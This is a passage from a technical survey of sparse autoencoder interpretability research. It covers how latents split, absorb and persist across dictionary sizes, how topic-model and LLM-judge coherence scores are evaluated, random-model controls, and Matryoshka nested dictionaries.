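The same weights can be computed for SAEs, with activations on each token in place of topic shares in each document. The gaps between dictionary sizes will be larger, though, because SAE researchers usually at least double the dictionary at each step, while Fukuyama and colleagues could raise K by one. A latent may therefore split several times between two sizes.

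### Moving latents from one SAE to another

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its active latents, so a researcher can add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one without retraining either. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call this stitching in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). If the added latent lowers the reconstruction error, it adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched SAE's reconstruction includes it twice.

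Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so the larger SAE's latents are sorted into two types by decoder direction. A latent is novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. Otherwise it is a reconstruction latent, which can replace the smaller SAE's latents that it resembles. All pairs above the threshold are linked, and each connected group is swapped as a whole.

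Most of the experiments used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The last column is calculated from their errors.

| Dictionary size | L0 | Squared error | Fall in error since previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
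| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

When the two smallest SAEs were compared, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents (43 per cent) were novel, and adding them all to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. One novel latent activates on "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs that activate this latent than on other inputs, twice the increase for the larger SAE.

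Leask and colleagues then moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. At each step, they first added the novel latents, which raised L0, and then swapped the groups, which lowered it. Both stages reduced the error on average, although swapping a group on its own generally increased it. Some latents from the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, so they looked like combinations rather than parts of a split.

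Different random weights can't explain much of this. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found a much smaller share with their stricter rule, but the 94 per cent figure is the right baseline here because it uses the same rule as the comparison between sizes.

The threshold of 0.7 came from inspecting the results, but a simple calculation gives almost the same number. Suppose an input has length one and a latent in the larger SAE reconstructs it exactly, while the smaller SAE uses a latent whose direction has cosine c with the input. The smaller SAE's squared error is 1 − c². Adding the larger SAE's latent overshoots the input and leaves a squared error of c², so it helps only if c² is below one half, or c is below 0.707. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the threshold was 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.41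 if three perpendicular latents in the smaller SAE share the input equally, though nobody has checked whether this explains the lower threshold.

A latent below the threshold can still be part of a split. In the earlier base64 example, suppose each kind's own direction is twice as strong as the direction they share. In a dictionary with one base64 latent, that latent would point at the average of the three kinds, and its cosine with each of the three combined latents in a larger dictionary would be 0.68. The rule would classify all three as novel. Adding one of them to the smaller dictionary would also reduce the error on its kind of text from 2.67 to 2.33, because it carries information about that kind. But the smaller dictionary already had a latent for base64, so novel latents don't always represent new concepts.

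### Breaking latents into smaller parts

Finding composite latents led Leask and colleagues to train another SAE to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. This meta-SAE has 2,304 latents, which they call meta-latents, and about four are active for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

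To test whether these decompositions made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so "science" and "German" are enough to identify Einstein. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and the other 45 per cent may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

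Many meta-latents were close to latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing their directions with the nearest ones from that SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Leask and colleagues conclude that large SAEs combine the latents of small ones. They illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE has six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one latent needs to be active per object.

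The similarity would also arise if the small dictionary's latents were combinations of the large dictionary's, rather than the reverse. Because of hedging, a narrow dictionary's latent for a concept can be an average of several more specific directions. A meta-SAE with few latents has to summarise the same specific directions and would probably find similar averages. The experiment shows that the two sets of directions are related, but not which set is more basic to the network.

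### Whether any size gives the right units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They conclude that no single dictionary size gives such a set, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

The evidence is strongest for incompleteness. In both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, the novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries lacked information that larger ones had. A much larger dictionary could still be complete, and Leask and colleagues note that they didn't study the very large SAEs that Anthropic has trained. They also trained every GPT-2 SAE on 300 million tokens with the same learning rate, which by Gao and colleagues' estimates puts the largest at a disadvantage. The case against atomic latents rests on a single dictionary, and half-explained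 directions are weak evidence that a latent has parts. Uniqueness depends mainly on how much training runs agree, and the 94 per cent match between SAEs of the same size, if anything, supports it. The low agreement that other researchers found under stricter rules is better evidence against it.

Many latents persist when the dictionary size changes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports how many latents in an SAE have a counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary of a series. The original SAEs had 32 or 64 active latents. To check the effect of sparsity, the paper repeats the test on SAEs of the same sizes with 128 active latents.

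| Dictionary size | In every larger dictionary | Same test, starting from k = 128 | In the k = 128 SAE of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 76.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 50.3% |

At the two larger sizes, a latent was about as likely to persist in every larger dictionary as to survive a change of k at its own size, so dictionary size is not the only setting that disrupts latents. But these matches compare only directions. A general latent can keep its direction after absorption, so a latent that persists by this test may still have changed in meaning.

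Together, the results give a researcher no reason to treat any one published dictionary as the list of a model's concepts. But they don't show that all its latents are arbitrary, and a latent that appears in dictionaries of several sizes is a better candidate for a concept than one that appears at only one size.

### Activation energy as mass

With a fixed threshold, each pair of latents either matches or doesn't. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, November 2026) instead measures what share of one latent corresponds to another. It uses optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move material from a set of sources to a set of destinations. Here, the sources are the latents of one SAE and the destinations are those of the other.

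The amount of material at a latent is its energy, the average of its squared activation when its decoder direction has length one. Suvorikova and colleagues divide each latent's energy by the SAE's total, which gives shares aⱼ for the first SAE and bₖ for the second. The cost of moving material from latent j to latent k depends on how closely their activations agree:

$$c_{jk}=2(1-\rho_{jk}),\qquad \rho_{jk}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}}$$

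Here h is a latent's activation, and the averages run over the same tokens for both SAEs. The cost is 0 if the two activations are always proportional and 2 if the latents are never active together. A transport plan P is a table of amounts in which row j sums to aⱼ and column k to bₖ. The method finds the plan that minimises the total cost plus a small penalty that favours spreading the material out. The share of latent j that corresponds to latent k is then Pⱼₖ/aⱼ.

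For a split, suppose a latent in the smaller SAE has activation 1 on ten tokens and is silent elsewhere. In the larger SAE, one latent has taken over six of these tokens and another the remaining four, with the same activations. The energies are in the ratio 10 to 6 to 4, so the activation similarities are

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{10\times 6}}=\sqrt{0.6}\approx 0.77,\qquad \frac{4}{\sqrt{10\times 4}}=\sqrt{0.4}\approx 0.63$$

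With a threshold of 0.7, the researcher would match the old latent to the first part but not the second, and would conclude that the old latent had become narrower and that an unrelated new one had appeared. If we consider only these three latents, the only possible transport plan sends 60 per cent of the old latent's energy to one part and 40 per cent to the other.

A part with a share s of the energy has similarity √s, so a threshold of 0.7 detects it only if it holds at least 49 per cent. If a latent splits into three equal parts, each has a similarity of 0.58, so the original latent would seem to vanish and three new ones to appear. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch any part with at least a quarter of the energy, but would also let in more accidental matches.

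Absorption produces a different pattern. Take the earlier example in which half of the inputs about animals are about birds. The first SAE has a latent for each concept, both with activation 1, and in the second a combined bird latent has absorbed the animal latent's activity on birds. The cheapest plan divides the energy of each row as follows:

| First SAE | To the animal latent, silent on birds | To the combined bird latent |
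|---|---|---|
| Animals | 50% | 50% |
| Birds | 0% | 100% |

The animal latent's energy divides between two latents, as it would in a split. But the combined latent gets half of its energy from the old bird latent, whereas each part of a split receives energy only from its parent. The columns of the plan are therefore as important as the rows for distinguishing this case from a split.

These clean patterns hold only when we consider the latents involved in isolation, and the absorption result also requires the spreading penalty to approach zero. In a complete dictionary, all latents compete for the same energy. The plan must also send every latent's energy somewhere, even if the other SAE has no similar latent. A vanished concept therefore shows up as energy moved at a high cost, not as an empty row.

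Suvorikova and colleagues have compared only SAEs of equal size with different random weights, so nobody has tested how well the method finds splits between sizes. They did find a partial match between two latents in SAEs for a very small model trained on children's stories. Both latents activated most on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75 per cent of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this made up only 55 per cent of the second's total. The first latent therefore resembles part of the second, which a single similarity score wouldn't show.

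The SAEs differed most in their weak or rare latents. With 3,072 and 6,144 latents on three larger models, the latents holding the top half of the energy accounted for 16 to 29 per cent of the transport cost, while those holding the last tenth accounted for 28 to 40 per cent.

### A working procedure

To compare two sizes, a researcher can combine these methods as follows:

1. Run both SAEs on the same held-out tokens and remove dead latents. Record each latent's energy and the sum of activation products for every pair that is ever active together. With 50 active latents in each SAE, a token adds to at most 2,500 pairs.
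2. Calculate the decoder similarity and activation similarity for these pairs, as well as the share of each latent's energy that falls on tokens where the other is active. In the 60/40 split, this last share is 100 per cent for both parts, so the smaller one isn't lost.
3. Compute a transport plan and classify the latents using the table below.
4. Repeat the comparison between two seeds of the same size, and between an SAE and itself. Any pattern that is just as common there has nothing to do with dictionary size.
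5. Check important cases by stitching. Add a supposedly new latent to the smaller SAE, or swap a supposed split for its parent, and record both the error and L0.
6. Add a third size to see whether splits continue along the same lines.

| What happened | Pattern in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Kept | Nearly all the energy moves between one latent and one partner at low cost |
| Split | One small-dictionary latent supplies several latents that are active on different inputs |
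| Repeated | As in a split, but the directions are nearly identical and nothing in the inputs predicts which latent is active |
| Absorbed | Part of a general latent's energy goes to a latent that also draws on a specific one |
| Merged | Several small-dictionary latents supply one latent |
| Vanished or new | A latent's energy moves only at high cost |

A split found in this way may not reflect anything in the network. Shi and colleagues describe a two-valued property in GPT-2 small, related to position in a sentence, that an SAE spread over at least ten latents. These latents activated on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no clear meaning. They suggest testing whether such latents have distinct causal roles. One could test this directly by switching off each latent in turn and comparing the effects on the model's output.

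Matching by activations also depends on the text. The average transport cost for the same pairs of SAEs differed by about 2.6 per cent between stories about animals and stories about families. The difference was small, but the energy shares and the activation similarities both changed. A concept that is missing from the sample can't be matched, and a very rare one has so little energy that losing it barely changes the overall cost. Researchers who care about a rare concept need text that contains it.

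The most serious problem is that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small examples in which the reconstruction is exact. In the first, one latent represents weak instances of a concept and another represents strong ones. They have the same decoder direction but are never active together, so their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. In the second, a concept always adds two perpendicular directions to the activation vector in equal amounts, and each latent represents one of them. The latents are always active together with equal strength, so their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder similarity is 0.

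Such extremes may be uncommon. Leask and colleagues compared latents from their two smallest GPT-2 SAEs and found that, for pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, one measure accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in the other. This is less reassuring for pairs below 0.5, which may include many parts of splits and combined latents. Two latents that match closely on both measures can also affect the model's output differently. If later layers don't respond to most of what two nearly parallel directions have in common, the small remaining difference can give the latents opposite effects. When the measures conflict, the researcher has to decide whether to compare latents by which inputs they detect, what they add to the reconstruction, or how they change the model's output.

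## Judging whether features make sense to people

Matching two dictionaries can show that one latent became three, but not whether a person would recognise a concept in any of them. Topic modellers long had a similar problem. They compared models by held-out likelihood and printed a few lists of top words to suggest that the topics made sense. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) had people read such lists in an experiment.

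### Finding the intruder

The word-intrusion test shows a person six words in random order. Five are a topic's most probable words, and the sixth is an intruder that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. Most people quickly pick "apple" out of *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*. If a topic's own words have little in common, people can only guess, and are right about a sixth of the time. The topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

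A second test, topic intrusion, checks how the model assigns topics to documents. A person reads the title and first few sentences of a document, then sees four topics, each shown as a list of eight words, and tries to pick the one that doesn't belong. Three are the document's most probable topics and the fourth is an intruder. The score is the log of the intruder's proportion in the document minus the log of the chosen topic's proportion, averaged over people. Picking the intruder scores zero. Picking a topic that makes up 20 per cent of the document when the intruder makes up 1 per cent scores log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.

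Chang and colleagues fitted LDA, pLSI and the correlated topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight online workers did each task. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, the correlated topic model, which can represent topics that tend to occur together, had the best held-out likelihood, with a perplexity of about 1,615, against 1,680 for LDA and 1,695 for pLSI. But the correlated model's topics generally scored worst on the human tasks, while LDA's usually scored best on word intrusion.

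Adding topics improved the likelihood of every model. For LDA on Wikipedia, perplexity fell from about 1,855 at 50 topics to 1,680 at 150. Word-intrusion scores tended to fall as likelihood rose, and Chang and colleagues suggest that finer topics are less useful to people. Their evidence about K is weaker than their evidence about models, since each collection provides only nine combinations of model and K, and the topic-intrusion scores of LDA and pLSI hardly changed with K. The test may also have lowered the correlated model's scores, because an intruder from a closely related topic is hard to spot. Still, after these results, researchers could not assume that the K with the best held-out fit also gives the most readable topics.

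### Automatic coherence

Experiments with people are slow, so topic modellers looked for formulas that would predict the results. The two best known check whether a topic's top words occur near each other in real text. *Choosing the Number of Topics in LDA Models* (Bystrov, Naboka-Krell and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, UMass coherence. The analyst takes each pair of top words, divides the number of documents containing both by the number containing the higher-ranked word, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. Many analysts then choose the K with the highest average coherence over all topics.

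Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) compares the overlap between two words with what chance would produce:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w,v)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(w,v)}{p(w)\,p(v)}}{-\log p(w,v)}$$

Here p(w) is the share of short stretches of text, usually ten words long, that contain the word w, and p(w,v) is the share that contain both w and v. NPMI is 0 if the words are independent and 1 if they only occur together. Suppose each word occurs in 1 per cent of stretches, and half of the stretches with one word also contain the other. Then p(w,v) is 0.005, and NPMI is log 50 divided by −log 0.005, or 3.91/5.30 = 0.74.

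The result depends on how rare the words are, even when the overlap stays at one half. The last column treats each stretch as a document.

| Stretches containing each word | Containing both | NPMI | UMass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.54 | −0.69 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.74 | −0.69 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.82 | −0.69 |

NPMI therefore favours topics with unusual vocabulary, and this mattered in practice. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed forty papers that introduced neural topic models. All forty claimed more coherent topics, but none had systematically tested the claim on people. Hoyle and colleagues then ran such a test with LDA and two neural models, using 50 topics per model and articles from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

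One of the neural models had a much higher average NPMI than LDA on Wikipedia, at 0.256 against 0.156. People did not see a similar gap; they found intruders somewhat more often in the neural model's topics, but rated the words in LDA's topics as more closely related. To estimate how often NPMI is misleading, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and compared them as if they came from two models. Between 31 and 48 per cent of the significant differences in NPMI had no counterpart in people's judgements, depending on the collection, task and reference text.

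One of the winning model's topics was *spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae*, with an NPMI of 0.456. People said they knew the words in this model's topics only about 70 per cent of the time, compared with over 90 per cent for the other two models. Leaving out answers from people who didn't know the words raised the model's scores considerably, so some of its narrow topics probably made sense to specialists. A topic with words such as *city, mayor, officials, governor* had an NPMI of only 0.09, yet everyone found its intruder.

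### Language models as judges

A language model can take the intrusion test in place of people. Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT the 300 topics from the 2021 experiments. Its ratings of how well the words belonged together correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings, compared with 0.44 for NPMI and 0.65 between groups of people. At word intrusion, ChatGPT found 72.2 per cent of the intruders and people found 71.2 per cent, but they often succeeded on different topics, and the correlation between their results was only 0.36.

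Stammbach and colleagues also used ChatGPT to choose K. They fitted 20 LDA models with between 20 and 400 topics to congressional bills, and did the same for Wikipedia articles. They first had ChatGPT rate the top words of some topics at each K. They then tried a second method based on documents:

1. Pick a few topics at random and take the ten documents in which each is most prominent.
2. Ask ChatGPT to give each document a short label.
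3. Measure how far the ten labels agree, which they call purity, and average this over the topics.

As a check, the researchers compared each model's grouping of the documents with categories that people had assigned. The bills had 21 such categories. Choosing by purity gave 20 topics, which was also where the model's grouping agreed best with the human one. Choosing by the word ratings gave 100, and the topics at that size looked sensible. On Wikipedia, purity had a correlation of 0.72 with the agreement between groupings, both for 45 broad categories and for 279 specific ones. The word ratings had a correlation of −0.38 for the broad categories and 0.03 for the specific ones.

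The prompt helped purity by stating whether the researcher wanted broad or narrow labels and listing the five most common human categories as examples, so the method works for someone who already knows roughly how fine the topics should be. Stammbach and colleagues had also developed the prompt on the bills, where the word ratings tracked the human grouping about as well as purity did (0.61 against 0.59), although they peaked at the wrong K. Purity also doesn't penalize repeated topics. If a health topic splits in two and ChatGPT labels every document in both halves "health", both halves are perfectly pure.

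Looking at documents as well as words still seems right, and more recent evaluations do so. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues) scores a model's topics and its representations of documents together. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) imitates the way social scientists use topics. A person or a language model reads seven documents and 15 top words from a topic, writes a label, and then judges how well the label fits seven other documents, in which the topic ranges from prominent to almost absent. For a good topic, the judged fit rises with the proportion of the topic that the model assigned to each document.

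NPMI did not predict which topics did well with people on this test, with correlations between −0.18 and 0.01. Larger language models judged individual documents about as reliably as a randomly chosen person did. Every topic model in the experiment had 50 topics, so the results don't show how the score changes with K. A single language model also replaces only one annotator, so it can't reveal disagreement among several people, which is a good sign that a topic is poor. In the *ProxAnn* experiments, the topics people disagreed about tended to be too broad or to mix several themes.

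### From topics to latents

SAE researchers went straight to language-model judges, because nobody can read through tens of thousands of latents. In the usual procedure, a language model reads some texts on which a latent is active and writes a one-sentence explanation. A judge, also a language model, then uses the explanation to predict the latent's activity on other texts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, describe three versions of the second step:

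- In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token.
- In detection, it only predicts whether a text contains any token that activates the latent.
- In fuzzing, it sees a text with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those are the ones that activate the latent.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so most large comparisons use the other two methods. With all three, a poor score may come from a poor explanation. A person may also recognise what a set of examples has in common but be unable to put it into a sentence. Paulo and Belrose avoid both problems by returning to intrusion. In their test, the judge sees five short texts and has to find the one that doesn't activate the latent. The tokens that activate the latent are highlighted in the other four texts, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. The four activating texts all come from the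 same tenth of the latent's activation strengths, which varies from trial to trial.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from four SAEs, trained on different layers of a very small language model. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, correlated with theirs at 0.85. That is strong agreement, but two SAE researchers aren't typical readers, and they saw only 10 to 20 trials per latent.

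Accuracy was higher, at 78 per cent, for examples from the strongest tenth of activations. In a variant of the test, all five texts activated the latent, but one came from a different tenth. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, found a very weak example among very strong ones 51 per cent of the time. This suggests that weak activations look different from strong ones for many latents, so a researcher who reads only the top examples will get too favourable an impression.

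However, the intruder test doesn't detect absorption. The "starts with S" latent from Gemma 2 2B, which fails to activate on "short", would probably pass, because the highlighted words would begin with S in four texts but not in the intruder. The latent that activates on "short" instead would do even better, since nearly the same word would be highlighted in all four of its texts. Detection and fuzzing have much the same weakness when the inactive examples are random, because few random texts contain the words on which the general latent should activate but doesn't.

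### Two biases in the average score

Researchers usually summarise a dictionary by averaging the scores of a random sample of its latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured fuzzing scores for SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Every SAE had 64 latents per activation dimension, so the dictionaries grew from about 33,000 latents to about 262,000. The scores rose with model size. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents in larger SAEs are more specific, which makes the judge's task easier.

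The larger models in this comparison also had larger dictionaries, so it can't show how much of the rise in scores came from the dictionary. Scores also rose when the models had random weights and had learned no concepts. A higher average score at a larger size is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has found better concepts.

Splitting alone can raise the average. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents that each score 0.80. In a larger dictionary, 900 of them are unchanged and the other 100 have each split into ten narrower latents that score 0.90. The new average is

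$$\frac{900\times0.80+1000\times0.90}{1900}\approx0.85$$

The larger dictionary covers the same concepts as the smaller one and has lost 100 general latents, yet its average score is higher. The average rises partly because the narrow latents are easier to describe and partly because there are more of them. A researcher can remove the effect of their number by matching latents across the two dictionaries, averaging the scores within each group of split latents, and counting each group once. This gives an average of 0.81 in this example.

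A harder intruder test would check whether people can tell a latent from its neighbours. In the base64 example, an ordinary English sentence is easy to spot among examples from the latent for digits. If the intruder is instead base64 text from the latent for letters, the judge has to see the distinction that the split created. If people can describe the latents but can't tell them apart from their neighbours, the larger dictionary has added little.

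The average also leaves out concepts for which the dictionary has no latent, and there can be many. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. Some directions were thousands of times more common than others, as concepts in language seem to be. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

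TopK could in principle have found the rare directions, since it recovered 99.9 per cent of all the directions when they were equally common. Artificial directions have no meaning to judge, but a real SAE that missed rare features could still get an excellent average interpretability score, because a sample of its latents would not include the features it missed. Korznikov and colleagues reasonably left dead latents out of their interpretability scores, but this also means that the scores do not penalise a wide dictionary for its wasted latents.

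To find missing concepts, a researcher has to start from a list of concepts, as Chuang did with experts' concepts for topic models. The researcher then looks for the latent that best predicts each concept's presence. Larger dictionaries have an advantage here too, because they contain more candidate latents. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the best single latent predicted properties such as a person's profession or the language of a text with 72 per cent accuracy, compared with 69 per cent in an SAE with random decoder directions.

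### Random models and random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues designed their experiment as a test of the scores themselves. If a high score shows that an SAE has found concepts the network learned, an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should score badly. They compared five versions of each Pythia model:

- the trained model
- the same model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
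- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input)
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of every token's embedding, so that a word never looked the same twice

Only the last version scored close to chance. On the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores clearly differed between trained and random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia-160M with 16 to 128 latents per dimension and report that the conclusion held at every dictionary size.

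These explanations can be correct. A random network still passes on information about which word it has received, so an SAE can find a latent for a particular word, and a language model can describe that latent correctly. But the explanations describe the text, and the network has contributed very little. Heap and colleagues found a sign of this when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as it should if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models. Plotting this spread beside the average score would add little extra work to a sweep. If the score rises with dictionary size while the spread falls, the new latents are probably detectors for single words. Repeated training is another useful check, as Gerasimov and colleagues showed with a random GPT-2.

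Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, keeping part of each one at or near its random starting values. In a "frozen decoder" the latents' directions stay fixed, and in a "frozen encoder" what the latents respond to stays fixed, apart from the threshold for activating. A "soft-frozen" decoder can change as long as each direction keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations for 200 latents from each SAE, then used them to predict which of 100 texts activated each latent. The ordinary BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

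The soft-frozen result is less damning than it looks. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a latent's direction turn by 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but this turn allows a soft-frozen latent to reach 0.6 with any concept. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a latent has practically no chance of starting within 0.8 of a given concept, but a latent can be useful at a much lower similarity. The soft-frozen SAE also has an ordinary trained encoder, which determines which texts activate a latent, and the explanation score measures only that.

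The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer control for this score, and it did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7. That is still uncomfortably high for latents that respond to random directions, and it may again reflect how much a random projection reveals about individual words. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. They ran the interpretability comparison only once and at a single dictionary size per model.

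In a sweep, controls are most informative when the researcher trains one at every size, because random versions can score higher as dictionaries grow. Suppose the average score rises from 0.80 to 0.88 between two sizes, while the score for a random network rises from 0.70 to 0.82. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, so the higher score is no reason to prefer the larger dictionary.

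## Keeping several sizes at once: nested dictionaries and merged latents

The tests described so far help a researcher choose one dictionary from a sweep and discard the rest. The researcher can avoid part of that choice by training dictionaries of several sizes nested inside one another, so that broad and narrow latents coexist, or by training one large dictionary and then merging its latents into as many groups as a task needs.

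### Training nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after the nested Russian dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the researcher chooses a series of sizes that ends with the full dictionary. For each size m, the first m latents (a prefix) must reconstruct the activation vector without the others. The loss adds up the errors:

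$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},\qquad \hat{x}_m=b+\sum_{i\le m}a_i d_i$$

Here 𝓜 is the set of sizes, aᵢ and dᵢ are the activation and decoder direction of latent i, b is the decoder bias, and the last term is the usual auxiliary loss against dead latents. The encoder runs once and selects the active latents from the whole dictionary. The prefix of size m then uses the active latents among the first m.

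The base64 example shows how this protects a parent concept. Every input is the sum of a direction for base64 and a direction for one of three kinds of base64 text. Suppose the dictionary has four latents and prefixes of sizes one and four.

| Dictionary | Squared error, first latent alone | Squared error, all four | L1 cost, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined latent per kind, one unused | 1.33 | 0 | 1.41 |
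| A base64 latent, then one latent per kind | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A base64 latent blended with a third of each kind, then latents for what is left | 0.67 | 0 | 1.97 |

An ordinary SAE's loss depends only on the last two columns, so the combined latents have the lowest loss. The nested loss adds the first column. If the penalty coefficient is small, the combined latents then have the highest loss, because a latent for one kind of text doesn't help reconstruct the other two. The nested loss discourages absorption for the same reason. If the base64 latent didn't fire on one kind of text, the first prefix couldn't reconstruct that text, and its error there would be 2 instead of 1.

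But the best dictionary in the table is the third, not the second. Its first latent is active on all base64 text, as desired, but its direction includes part of every kind of base64 text. This is hedging, and Chanin and colleagues point out that nested training encourages it because an early prefix is in effect a very narrow SAE. *HiPACE* (2026), an analysis of absorption, notes that the first latent matches the parent only under an extra assumption, such as suitable centring of the data.

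Hedging and absorption push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance them by giving each prefix's loss its own weight. In a simulation with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave nearly perfect latents, while much higher weights caused hedging and a weight of zero caused absorption. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and five prefixes on Gemma 2 2B, using ten seeds per setting. Giving each prefix about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both equal weights and an ordinary SAE on probing, splitting and one of two tests of removing a single concept. The other removal test favoured higher weights, a result they could not explain. But one set of weights can't suit every concept. In the base64 table, no weight makes the second dictionary the best, because the third is at least as good in every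 column.

### What nesting gains and costs

Bussmann and colleagues first studied a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same L0 had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general latent for female words still activated on all of these words.

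Their main experiment used Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

The absorption rate comes from SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs. SAEBench also counts letter latents that activate too weakly, so its rate isn't comparable with those in *A is for Absorption*. Classifiers that used a single latent to recognise properties such as profession or sentiment also did better with Matryoshka SAEs than with BatchTopK SAEs at every L0. Automatic explanations of the latents scored about the same for both. When Gemma ran on the reconstructions, the Matryoshka SAEs' disadvantage disappeared at higher L0, so the lost variance may have little effect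 on the model.

Most scores improved or held steady as the nested dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often got worse. This is the most useful result for choosing a size, because it means a researcher who uses nested training risks less by choosing a dictionary that is too wide. The evidence comes mostly from one layer of one model, and the absorption test covers only first letters. On a model trained to play chess, where the true concepts are known, nesting brought no clear advantage and did slightly worse at high L0.

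Nesting five prefixes made training take about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues also cut a nested dictionary of 36,864 latents at each of its five sizes and found that the prefixes explained less variance than ordinary SAEs trained separately at the same size and L0.

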